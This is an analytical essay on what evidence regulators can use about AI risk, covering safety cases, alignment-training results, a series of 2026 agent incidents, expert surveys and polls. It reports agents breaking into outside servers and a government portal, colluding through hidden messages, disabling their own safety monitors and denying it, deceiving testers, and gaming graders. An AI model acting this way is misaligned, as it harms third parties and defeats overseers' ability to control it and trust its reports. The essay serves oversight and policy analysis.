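A safety case sets out such an argument so that other people can examine each part. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI and distinguished four kinds of argument: that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system would behave well even though it could cause one, and that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Later that year, *Safety case template for frontier AI* set out an argument of the first kind, applied to hacking. Feakins and colleagues re-examined the foundations of AI safety cases in 2026.

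In outline, a developer writing a safety case goes through these steps:

1. State the main claim, including the model, how people will use it and for how long.
2. Divide the claim into sub-claims that would together make it true.
3. Give the evidence for each sub-claim.
4. Look for ways each sub-claim could be false despite the evidence.
5. Strengthen the weakest part, or make a more modest claim.

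Suppose a company wants its own programmers to use a new model for three months. Its main claim is that the model cannot break into a well-defended outside network during that time. Independent assessors read the case and estimate the chance that each sub-claim is false. The figures are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The company has identified every realistic way to break in | Review by security specialists | 5% |
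| The test tasks are no harder than real break-ins | Human hackers' times on both | 3% |
| The testers got the best out of the model | Two teams worked on it separately | 4% |
| The model failed every task | Complete records of the tests | 0.1% |
| Staff will use the same model with the same tools | Company rules and software checks | 2% |

The argument fails if any sub-claim is false. Adding each one's chance of being false shows that the argument has at most about a 14% chance of failing, whether or not the sub-claims tend to fail together. The chance of a break-in could be lower, since the model might still be unable to attempt one or might not try. But a 14% limit leaves too much doubt for a company to call the model proven safe.

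The weakest part of the case is the list of ways to break in. Repeating the tests would hardly help, since even perfect test records would reduce the doubt by only 0.1 percentage points. Having a second group of specialists look for missing methods would help much more. A regulator who saw only that the model had failed thousands of tasks would have seen just the strongest part of the case.

If the next model succeeds at one of the tasks, the fourth sub-claim is false and the argument fails. The company might then promise better safeguards or point to the model's good behaviour, but it would need a new safety case. A regulator could plan for this by requiring the company to say in advance what evidence it will offer when the inability argument no longer holds.

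### What a model tends to do

Evidence that a model behaves well is harder to get than evidence that it lacks an ability. Models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without mentioning it.

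Even if a model never recognises a test, its score may reflect practice. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried ways to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where a model could achieve its goal unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved. The amounts in the table are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes.

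| Extra training | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of a model behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, but with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of good advice to people facing their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

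The last two kinds of training produced the same score, but the advice examples used much less text and involved situations quite unlike the test. The model trained on advice also did best overall in a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test could lower the test score without improving results on other audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

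A regulator shown only a misbehaviour rate of 1% could not tell which training had produced it. To interpret that rate, the regulator would need to know what the model had trained on and to have tests that the developer had never seen. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that Anthropic's audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. Their results are good evidence that alignment training can carry over to new situations, but they do not show that it has done so in every situation that matters.

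The developer's records may need to cover more than the last stage of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, before giving them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could still adopt different values, depending on the earlier documents. A regulator that inspected only the last stage could not have explained the difference.

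Progress is quicker on bad behaviour that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods reduced all ten problems, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had not worked on and to models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents also did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. A regulator could reasonably expect developers to fix problems of this kind before release. But the same speed makes it easy to train a model to do well on any published test, and the method depends on a good measurement, which nobody has for a future loss of control.

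Anthropic's own researchers report mixed results. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, which showed that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. *Teaching Claude Why* also gives an example of poor generalization. The safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations and did not prepare them well for situations in which they could act through software tools.

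A regulator could conclude from Lindsey's assessment that a model should be permitted only for the kinds of use that testers have examined. If a model behaved well as a chatbot, that would not justify using it as an agent with access to a company's computers.

Lindsey also reports that his team, which used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how neural networks function, has moved towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. That is a sensible response to present dangers, but it suggests that a regulator should not count on a complete explanation of a frontier model soon. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but Lindsey reports that models are getting better at solving problems without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra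 was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So at least one source of evidence about behaviour, like the argument from inability, is becoming weaker as models improve.

Today's models may still behave well most of the time. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current language models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. A regulator who accepted both judgements could allow a current model but refuse to treat its good record as evidence about a much more capable successor.

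### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was supposed to be much better at completing tasks without human help. On 28 September the company announced that it was holding the new model back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that improvement against unauthorised behaviour.

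Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks during internal testing. Beaumont described a delay to the model's release, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release it. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter recorded the release of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

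The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can find problems serious enough to stop a release. Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. A model that deceives its testers is capable of deception and at least sometimes inclined to it, but one that does not may still deceive in a situation the testers have not found.

A regulator could have concluded much less about how safe OpenAI's released models were. Jain's phrase did not indicate how far short the model fell, and OpenAI had set the standard itself. The company must have considered GPT-6 Astra good enough to release a few weeks earlier. A regulator would need both models' results on the same tests to judge whether the new model was much worse or OpenAI had become stricter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases, which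 fits the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

The persistence that made GPT-6.1 more useful may also have made it harder to control. A model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are limits its users or developer meant it to respect. A developer therefore cannot always remove the dangerous behaviour without losing some of what customers would pay for.

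The decision covered only release to customers, so employees may still be able to use the model. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI isolates its models from other systems during research, and tests a model's alignment and monitors it closely when employees begin to use it.

Before releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI might have dealt with the cause of the bad behaviour, or it might have trained the model on situations like those in the tests, which Kutasov and colleagues found to be much less effective in other situations. Repeated attempts could also produce a misleading pass. Suppose a test catches a badly behaved model four times out of five. A developer that makes small changes after each failure, without fixing the underlying problem, has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts. The reports about GPT-6.1 do not suggest that OpenAI did this, but a regulator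 that saw only the final result could not rule it out. A regulator can solve this problem by requiring the results of every attempt, as the FDA does with drug trials.

On the day it held back GPT-6.1, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases during training. They cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and investigations of misbehavior by models. OpenAI says safety cases are hard to make rigorous because each level of AI capability brings new complexity. If a safety case for GPT-6.2 followed these guidelines, an outside reader should be able to learn why GPT-6.1 misbehaved and what evidence OpenAI has that the cause is gone. A regulator could refuse permission until the developer had answered both questions and an independent evaluator had run tests not used in the model's training.

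## Accidents and misbehaviour in use as evidence

An incident proves that a failure is possible. If a developer claims that its models cannot escape a test environment, one escape refutes the claim, however many successful tests preceded it. Incidents are much weaker evidence about how often a failure happens, or whether a worse one is coming. Both limits mattered in 2026, when OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its agents had done things nobody wanted. Most happened during training or testing, but several affected organisations that had no part in either.

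### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI often took weeks or months to discover what its agents had done.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI noticed | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents posted on a German wiki | From mid-May | Some weeks before it became public | Around the start of September |
| An agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
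| A model spent cryptocurrency without permission | 26 June | September | Mid-October |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | 10–13 July | 19–20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Two agents weakened safety monitoring | 3 and 6 October | By 20 October | 20 October |

The attack on Hugging Face is the most serious known case, and OpenAI had earlier warning signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on a company server in May, and one reached the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI noticed such activity in late May. But the managers who handled an outage on that server in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and OpenAI resumed testing after repairs. Within days the agents were online again. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers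 and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the company disclosed its involvement two days later.

The Medicare breach did less harm, but the delay was longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government website that publishes health statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but took another 29 days to tell Australia, by writing to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office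 nine days later.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". His government said the agent had not accessed personal information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents did.

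Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four critical. In one of those two, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request.

Four days later OpenAI disclosed the two cases of weakened monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one agent had been told not to send messages on a workplace chat app and took this as permission to switch off alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

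### From a count to a rate

A regulator can turn a count of incidents into a rate only if it knows how many times the models were run and what share of the failures became known. If models fail at a rate r over N runs, and the developer detects and publishes a fraction d of the failures, the expected number of published cases is N × r × d.

OpenAI told Australia that its review had covered "billions" of runs. If there were 2 billion runs and OpenAI found every failure, the 19 published cases would mean one failure in about 105 million runs. If OpenAI found only one in every 1,000 failures, the true rate would be one in about 105,000 runs, but the published list would be the same.

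An average over all runs would also hide which tasks are more dangerous. The test that led to the Hugging Face attack had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. A developer that gives its models harder work could see many more incidents even if the models stay the same.

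After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA could estimate how many more crashes to expect because it knew roughly how much the fleet would fly. Nobody has comparable figures for AI agents, and outsiders keep finding cases that OpenAI had not published. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the agents had reached 12 more websites. Researchers documented more than 15,000 edits by agents to the German wiki. OpenAI had known about the wiki but explained that it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Leaving out similar cases is reasonable in a public explanation, but it means the published cases can't be used to count incidents.

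A company that discloses more incidents can look more dangerous than its rivals. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public sources, 21 of them from documents that Anthropic published about its own models. That share is better evidence of how much Anthropic reports than of how its models compare with others. METR adds that many public accounts contain too little information to interpret easily.

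Growth in the number of reports is a poor guide to trends for the same reason. OpenAI published the first six reports under a new disclosure policy in mid-September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later the list had 19 cases. Counting them by publication date would show a sudden wave of misbehaviour in the autumn, although most of it had happened in spring and early summer.

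Even an accurate rate of small incidents would not reveal the chance of a catastrophe. The oil refinery at Texas City had a low rate of reported injuries in 2004, the year before an explosion there killed 15 people. Its count of minor injuries revealed little about the state of its equipment. The Hugging Face attack showed that models can get past isolation and work together without permission. It did not show that they can prevent people from switching them off, since OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the model mainly responsible. The 2026 incidents cannot show how likely a future model is to prevent a shutdown.

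### Warning signs or ordinary faults

Much of the record fits an unalarming explanation. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* summarises reports in which the companies mostly blamed small operational mistakes that gave agents internet access, and tasks that were too hard or impossible. Anthropic found three cases of its models hacking outside companies, and Meta had a similar case. Both companies traced the internet access to a mistake by the same testing contractor, Irregular, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In July OpenAI (2026) described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face already had the answer they needed but carried on for days because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it. If this explanation is right, the remedy is for engineers to isolate agents better, set clearer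 tasks, and allow agents to give up.

OpenAI's August report nevertheless called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". Some agents had stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and passwords that might be useful to the group. This resembles instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals can all have reason to acquire resources and avoid interference. Some agents also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then continued. In a discussion of alignment problems that OpenAI had disclosed, Zvi Mowshowitz called models getting around restrictions to finish a task "the most classic alignment failure of all".

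These two accounts are more compatible than they seem. A model can escape control without wanting power if it treats people's limits as obstacles to finishing the job and is capable enough to get past them. Over-persistence may therefore correctly describe what happened and still be a reason for alarm.

The main disagreement is about whether fixes will keep working as models improve. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that OpenAI's training probably rewarded cheating whenever the automated grader failed to notice it. OpenAI's own investigation supports him, since it found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one training run and that the training reinforced them. A known cause is easier to fix, and OpenAI has since improved its graders, cut off internet access during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. But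 more capable models can find cheats that graders are less likely to spot.

The October cases provide some evidence for each side. They happened after many of those repairs, so the repairs had not removed the tendency to work around limits. But OpenAI found and disclosed both cases within 17 days instead of several months, which suggests that its monitoring had improved.

### Data that could settle the dispute

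OpenAI says the monitoring cases may be "benign" over-persistence but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Such a test could give agents thousands of coding jobs in which a component gets in the way. The component would be a safety monitor in half the jobs and something equally inconvenient but unrelated to safety in the rest. Carelessness would be a good explanation if agents removed both kinds 2% of the time, but not if they removed 2% of the ordinary components and 10% of the monitors.

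Researchers could also give agents an easy way to report that a task is impossible, without penalty. If impossible tasks are the main cause of misbehaviour, most of the misbehaviour should then disappear. Repeating the same tasks with each new model, under equally careful monitoring, would show whether fixes last.

Regulators also need an estimate of how much misbehaviour nobody notices. They could use the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a company's monitor finds 40 incidents and an outside evaluator, searching the same records independently, finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The evaluator has caught 12 of the company's 40, or 30%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, its 30 finds imply a total of about 100. Together they have found 58, which leaves about 42 that neither noticed. The true number would be higher if both tend to miss the same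 well-hidden cases.

Evidence from incidents depends on records that developers hold. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should contain and what developers should keep for investigators. An agent's written reasoning can help identify a cause, but it has become less revealing in the newest models, so investigators will need more complete records of what agents do.

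Investigators also need access to the company's own decisions. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, examined the Hugging Face attack without payment, sending three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They looked mainly at how the models behaved between 7 and 13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own investigation. Their work can help explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why the signs from May did not reach the people who could have stopped the attack.

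### How the incidents changed decisions

The Hugging Face attack changed minds quickly. American lawmakers introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Fifteen states demanded that evidence be kept, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, "I think it is a good time to slow down." In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay citing the attack among his reasons for changing his mind about slowing AI development.

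Altman's and Amodei's reactions are significant because both men lead companies that would lose money by slowing down. But their reactions are not independent confirmation that the danger is growing, since both men were reacting to the same event. The Korea Times reported that President Trump also knew of the event and continued to urge the industry to police itself.

It is also easy to credit an incident with a decision already made. Albanese promised national AI laws for early 2027 at a press conference in Sydney (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*), before OpenAI told his government about the Medicare breach. The breach then led Australia to set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

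### Waiting for a disaster, or reacting to one case

A government could wait until AI has caused a disaster before restricting it. American drug law developed this way, but the country survived its drug disasters with its institutions intact. After a permanent loss of control over AI, people might have proof of the danger but be unable to act on it. A smaller disaster is not guaranteed to come first.

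Smaller incidents can also make people less cautious. Hot gas damaged seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before Challenger was lost, and managers came to regard the damage as tolerable because each crew had returned safely. Mowshowitz worries about something similar in AI. He wrote, "We have become numb to all this." In his view, people now expect models to misbehave and respond only when the misbehaviour causes a practical problem for a planned release.

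A law based on one vivid case may address the wrong weakness, because the facts are usually incomplete at first. On 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, neither it nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI's technical report was still a month away. OpenAI was able to stop its models in July, but for nine days after they began using Hugging Face passwords, it did not know they needed stopping. Better monitoring would have helped more than a stronger power to shut them down, although that power could be vital if a company knew of an attack and refused to act.

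Reporting deadlines have a similar weakness if they start only when a developer becomes aware of an incident. For the Medicare breach, such a deadline could have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to notify Australia, but not the roughly 54 days before it recorded the breach. Some of the events would not have to be reported at all, because the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover them, according to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog (Fortune, 2026).

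When a regulator sets out in advance which results would halt a model, it could include incidents that harm nobody. For example, it might halt a model if an agent disables its monitor and then denies it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to stop using GPT-6 Astra for similar work in October until the company could explain the behaviour. The rule would also give developers a reason to search less carefully for incidents, so the regulator would need outside monitoring and heavier penalties for concealing an incident than for having one.

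## Expert judgement and public opinion

An authority that has no proof that an AI system is safe can treat people's opinions as evidence of how dangerous the system is, or as consent to the danger. Surgery requires both the surgeon's estimate of the risk and the patient's consent, and neither can replace the other. Researchers' opinions about AI are mainly useful as evidence of how dangerous it is, while public opinion matters more for consent.

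### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its largest round, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered that question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

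With so much disagreement, the choice of average matters. The mean here is three times the median, and an expected-value calculation should use the mean.

Only about 15% of the researchers invited to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) took part. One commenter suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had been less likely to open the survey, which could have raised the average risk estimate considerably. But even if everyone who didn't take part had answered 0%, the mean would still be about 2.4%, more than twice the break-even risk for a system whose possible loss is 100 times its benefit.

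The wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that the median answer was 5% for four versions of the risk question and 10% for another. The 10% came from a question about disaster caused by people's inability to control AI, which is only one way AI could cause disaster. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so these answers are rough impressions rather than careful estimates.

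The answers depend even more on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a talk at Harvard University nearly the same question. Before the talk, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried than most.

The biggest surveys are now old. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). A University College London survey reached 4,260, but it took place in summer 2024, before models that reason at length were available, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.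 That result reflects views on policy as well as danger, since researchers who agree on the risk may disagree about whether it is worth taking.

Two recent studies asked about narrower events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public answered questions in May and June 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round study of 272 experts in late 2025. The table gives the medians from AI Impacts and the panel's experts, and Noetel's main result.

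| Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no date | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of all people within five years, by 2100, if AI progress is slow | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% |
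| 272 experts, 2025 | A catastrophe by 2030, for each of 24 kinds of AI risk | At least 10% for 18 of the 24 |

The last row, which looks the most alarming, uses a broad definition of catastrophe. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the term can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm such as the collapse of privacy. The panel's experts put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid progress. A regulator that quotes an expert figure for "catastrophe" therefore needs to state which event the experts had in mind.

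Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement gives an authority little additional evidence, because the models probably learned from the same published polls and arguments. Kauk warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among people.

### Warnings from insiders, and the sceptics

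Prominent individuals disagree at least as much as survey respondents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom" from AI, including 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% from Dario Amodei and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It includes the caveat that people mean different things by "doom". For example, it lists 46% for Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI with human feedback. This was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

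Christiano has since become more worried about the near future. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him in September as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. Forbes Australia reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He is concerned about reward hacking, in which models learn to game their grading. Others can check that part of his argument, and OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports it, but nobody can check the three-year estimate in the same way.

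Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long dismissed the idea that AI will take over. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI will change society over decades, because people and institutions are slow to adopt new technology. If so, governments will have time to respond. The argument is more convincing for jobs than for loss of control, since the models that attacked Hugging Face had not yet reached any customers.

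Employees of AI companies have unusual knowledge of unreleased models. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and could then become too capable for people to understand or control. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier development. They did not ask the government to use those tools yet, so people with very different estimates of the risk could sign.

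In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

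These warnings deserve weight because the people giving them could lose money or jobs if governments listened. But the signatories are self-selected, and people who fear AI may be more likely both to join a company's safety team and to sign a letter. Colleagues also influence one another, so a thousand signatures represent far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

### How well forecasters have done

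Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of human extinction, which nobody can yet score. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress.

- **Mathematics.** In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.
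- **Benchmarks.** Todd was more optimistic than most but predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September.
- **Revenue.** Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They had passed $100 billion by July.

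Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts of AI progress. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the same pattern on hard programming problems. The median expert surveyed expected models to score 14% in 2026, but Todd notes that they reached 53% by the end of 2025.

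Forecasters have been right about some things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year's benchmarks were mostly about right. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic growth. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that society adopts AI slowly, even though AI's abilities have grown much faster than expected.

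The 2026 panel of experts thought catastrophe about five times as likely if AI progress was rapid. Underestimating progress is a different error from underestimating danger, but one can lead to the other. Experts who expected slow progress should now raise their estimates of the risk, unless they have also learned something reassuring.

A good short-term forecasting record does not settle whose long-term estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, yet Kauk notes that the two groups' estimates of the risk from AI differ roughly tenfold.

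Expert disagreement still gives regulators good evidence that the danger is neither proven nor absurd, and that a developer who calls it negligible has not convinced the field. It cannot show whether a particular model meets a limit of 1%. Experts' forecasting record also gives regulators a reason to tie safeguards to measured abilities instead of dates. If a rule written in 2024 had been set to begin when experts expected AI to solve famous mathematical problems, it would have taken effect 28 years late.

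### Consensus and consent as conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for controls on AI, organised it. The Statement has more than 71,000 signatures, according to the institute's web page. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

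The Statement puts the burden of proof on developers and sets a high standard of evidence. But it does not define either of its two conditions or specify who would certify that developers have met them.

One way to measure consensus would be to repeat the AI Impacts survey and require 95% of researchers to put the risk below 1%. In 2023 about one respondent in 20 put it at 70% or higher, so this test would let a small minority block development as long as they remained unconvinced. Requiring only the median estimate to be below 1% would remove that veto, but it could allow a system that almost half of researchers considered too dangerous.

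A survey would capture researchers' general mood, but the decision concerns a particular system. It would be better for a panel of scientists to examine the developer's safety case and publish how far its members agree. The United Nations already backs an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which warned in September 2026 that safeguards were "unravelling". Such a panel could certify consensus if it had access to unreleased models. It would need members from outside the AI companies, but excluding everyone who has worked at one would leave out many of the people who know those models best.

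Public buy-in could mean a favourable poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and these might give different answers. A parliamentary vote has the advantage that voters can hold someone responsible for it, but it would cover only one country.

Critics say the rule amounts to a permanent ban. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. Developers may also be unable to show that superintelligence is safe without first building it. Supporters deny that they want a permanent ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point in the title of *New Statement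 Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

Which side is right depends on unfinished research. The ban could end if scientists learn to verify a system from its design or to draw reliable conclusions from weaker models. If only a finished superintelligence can provide the evidence, the ban would be permanent, whatever its supporters intend. The public could also withhold consent after the safety condition is met, just as opposition to genetically modified crops persisted in Europe.

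The Institute has since made a more specific proposal. Its president, Aguirre, called in *Statement* (2026) for licences both before development and before release, and for a halt to AI that improves itself. A licensing authority would at least provide the missing certifier. Andrea Miotti still wants an outright prohibition, and argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should not wait for another warning shot.

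### What the public wants

Most Americans want AI development to slow down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though the wording of the question varied from poll to poll. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

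The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, commissioned its own poll and published it with the Statement. In that poll, 64% of Americans did not want superintelligence developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present unregulated development. Few people would say yes to building something before it is safe, so a question that mentions a drawback of caution is a harder test. In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. However, the Gallup question did not mention that delay might let a rival country get ahead or leave a cure undiscovered.

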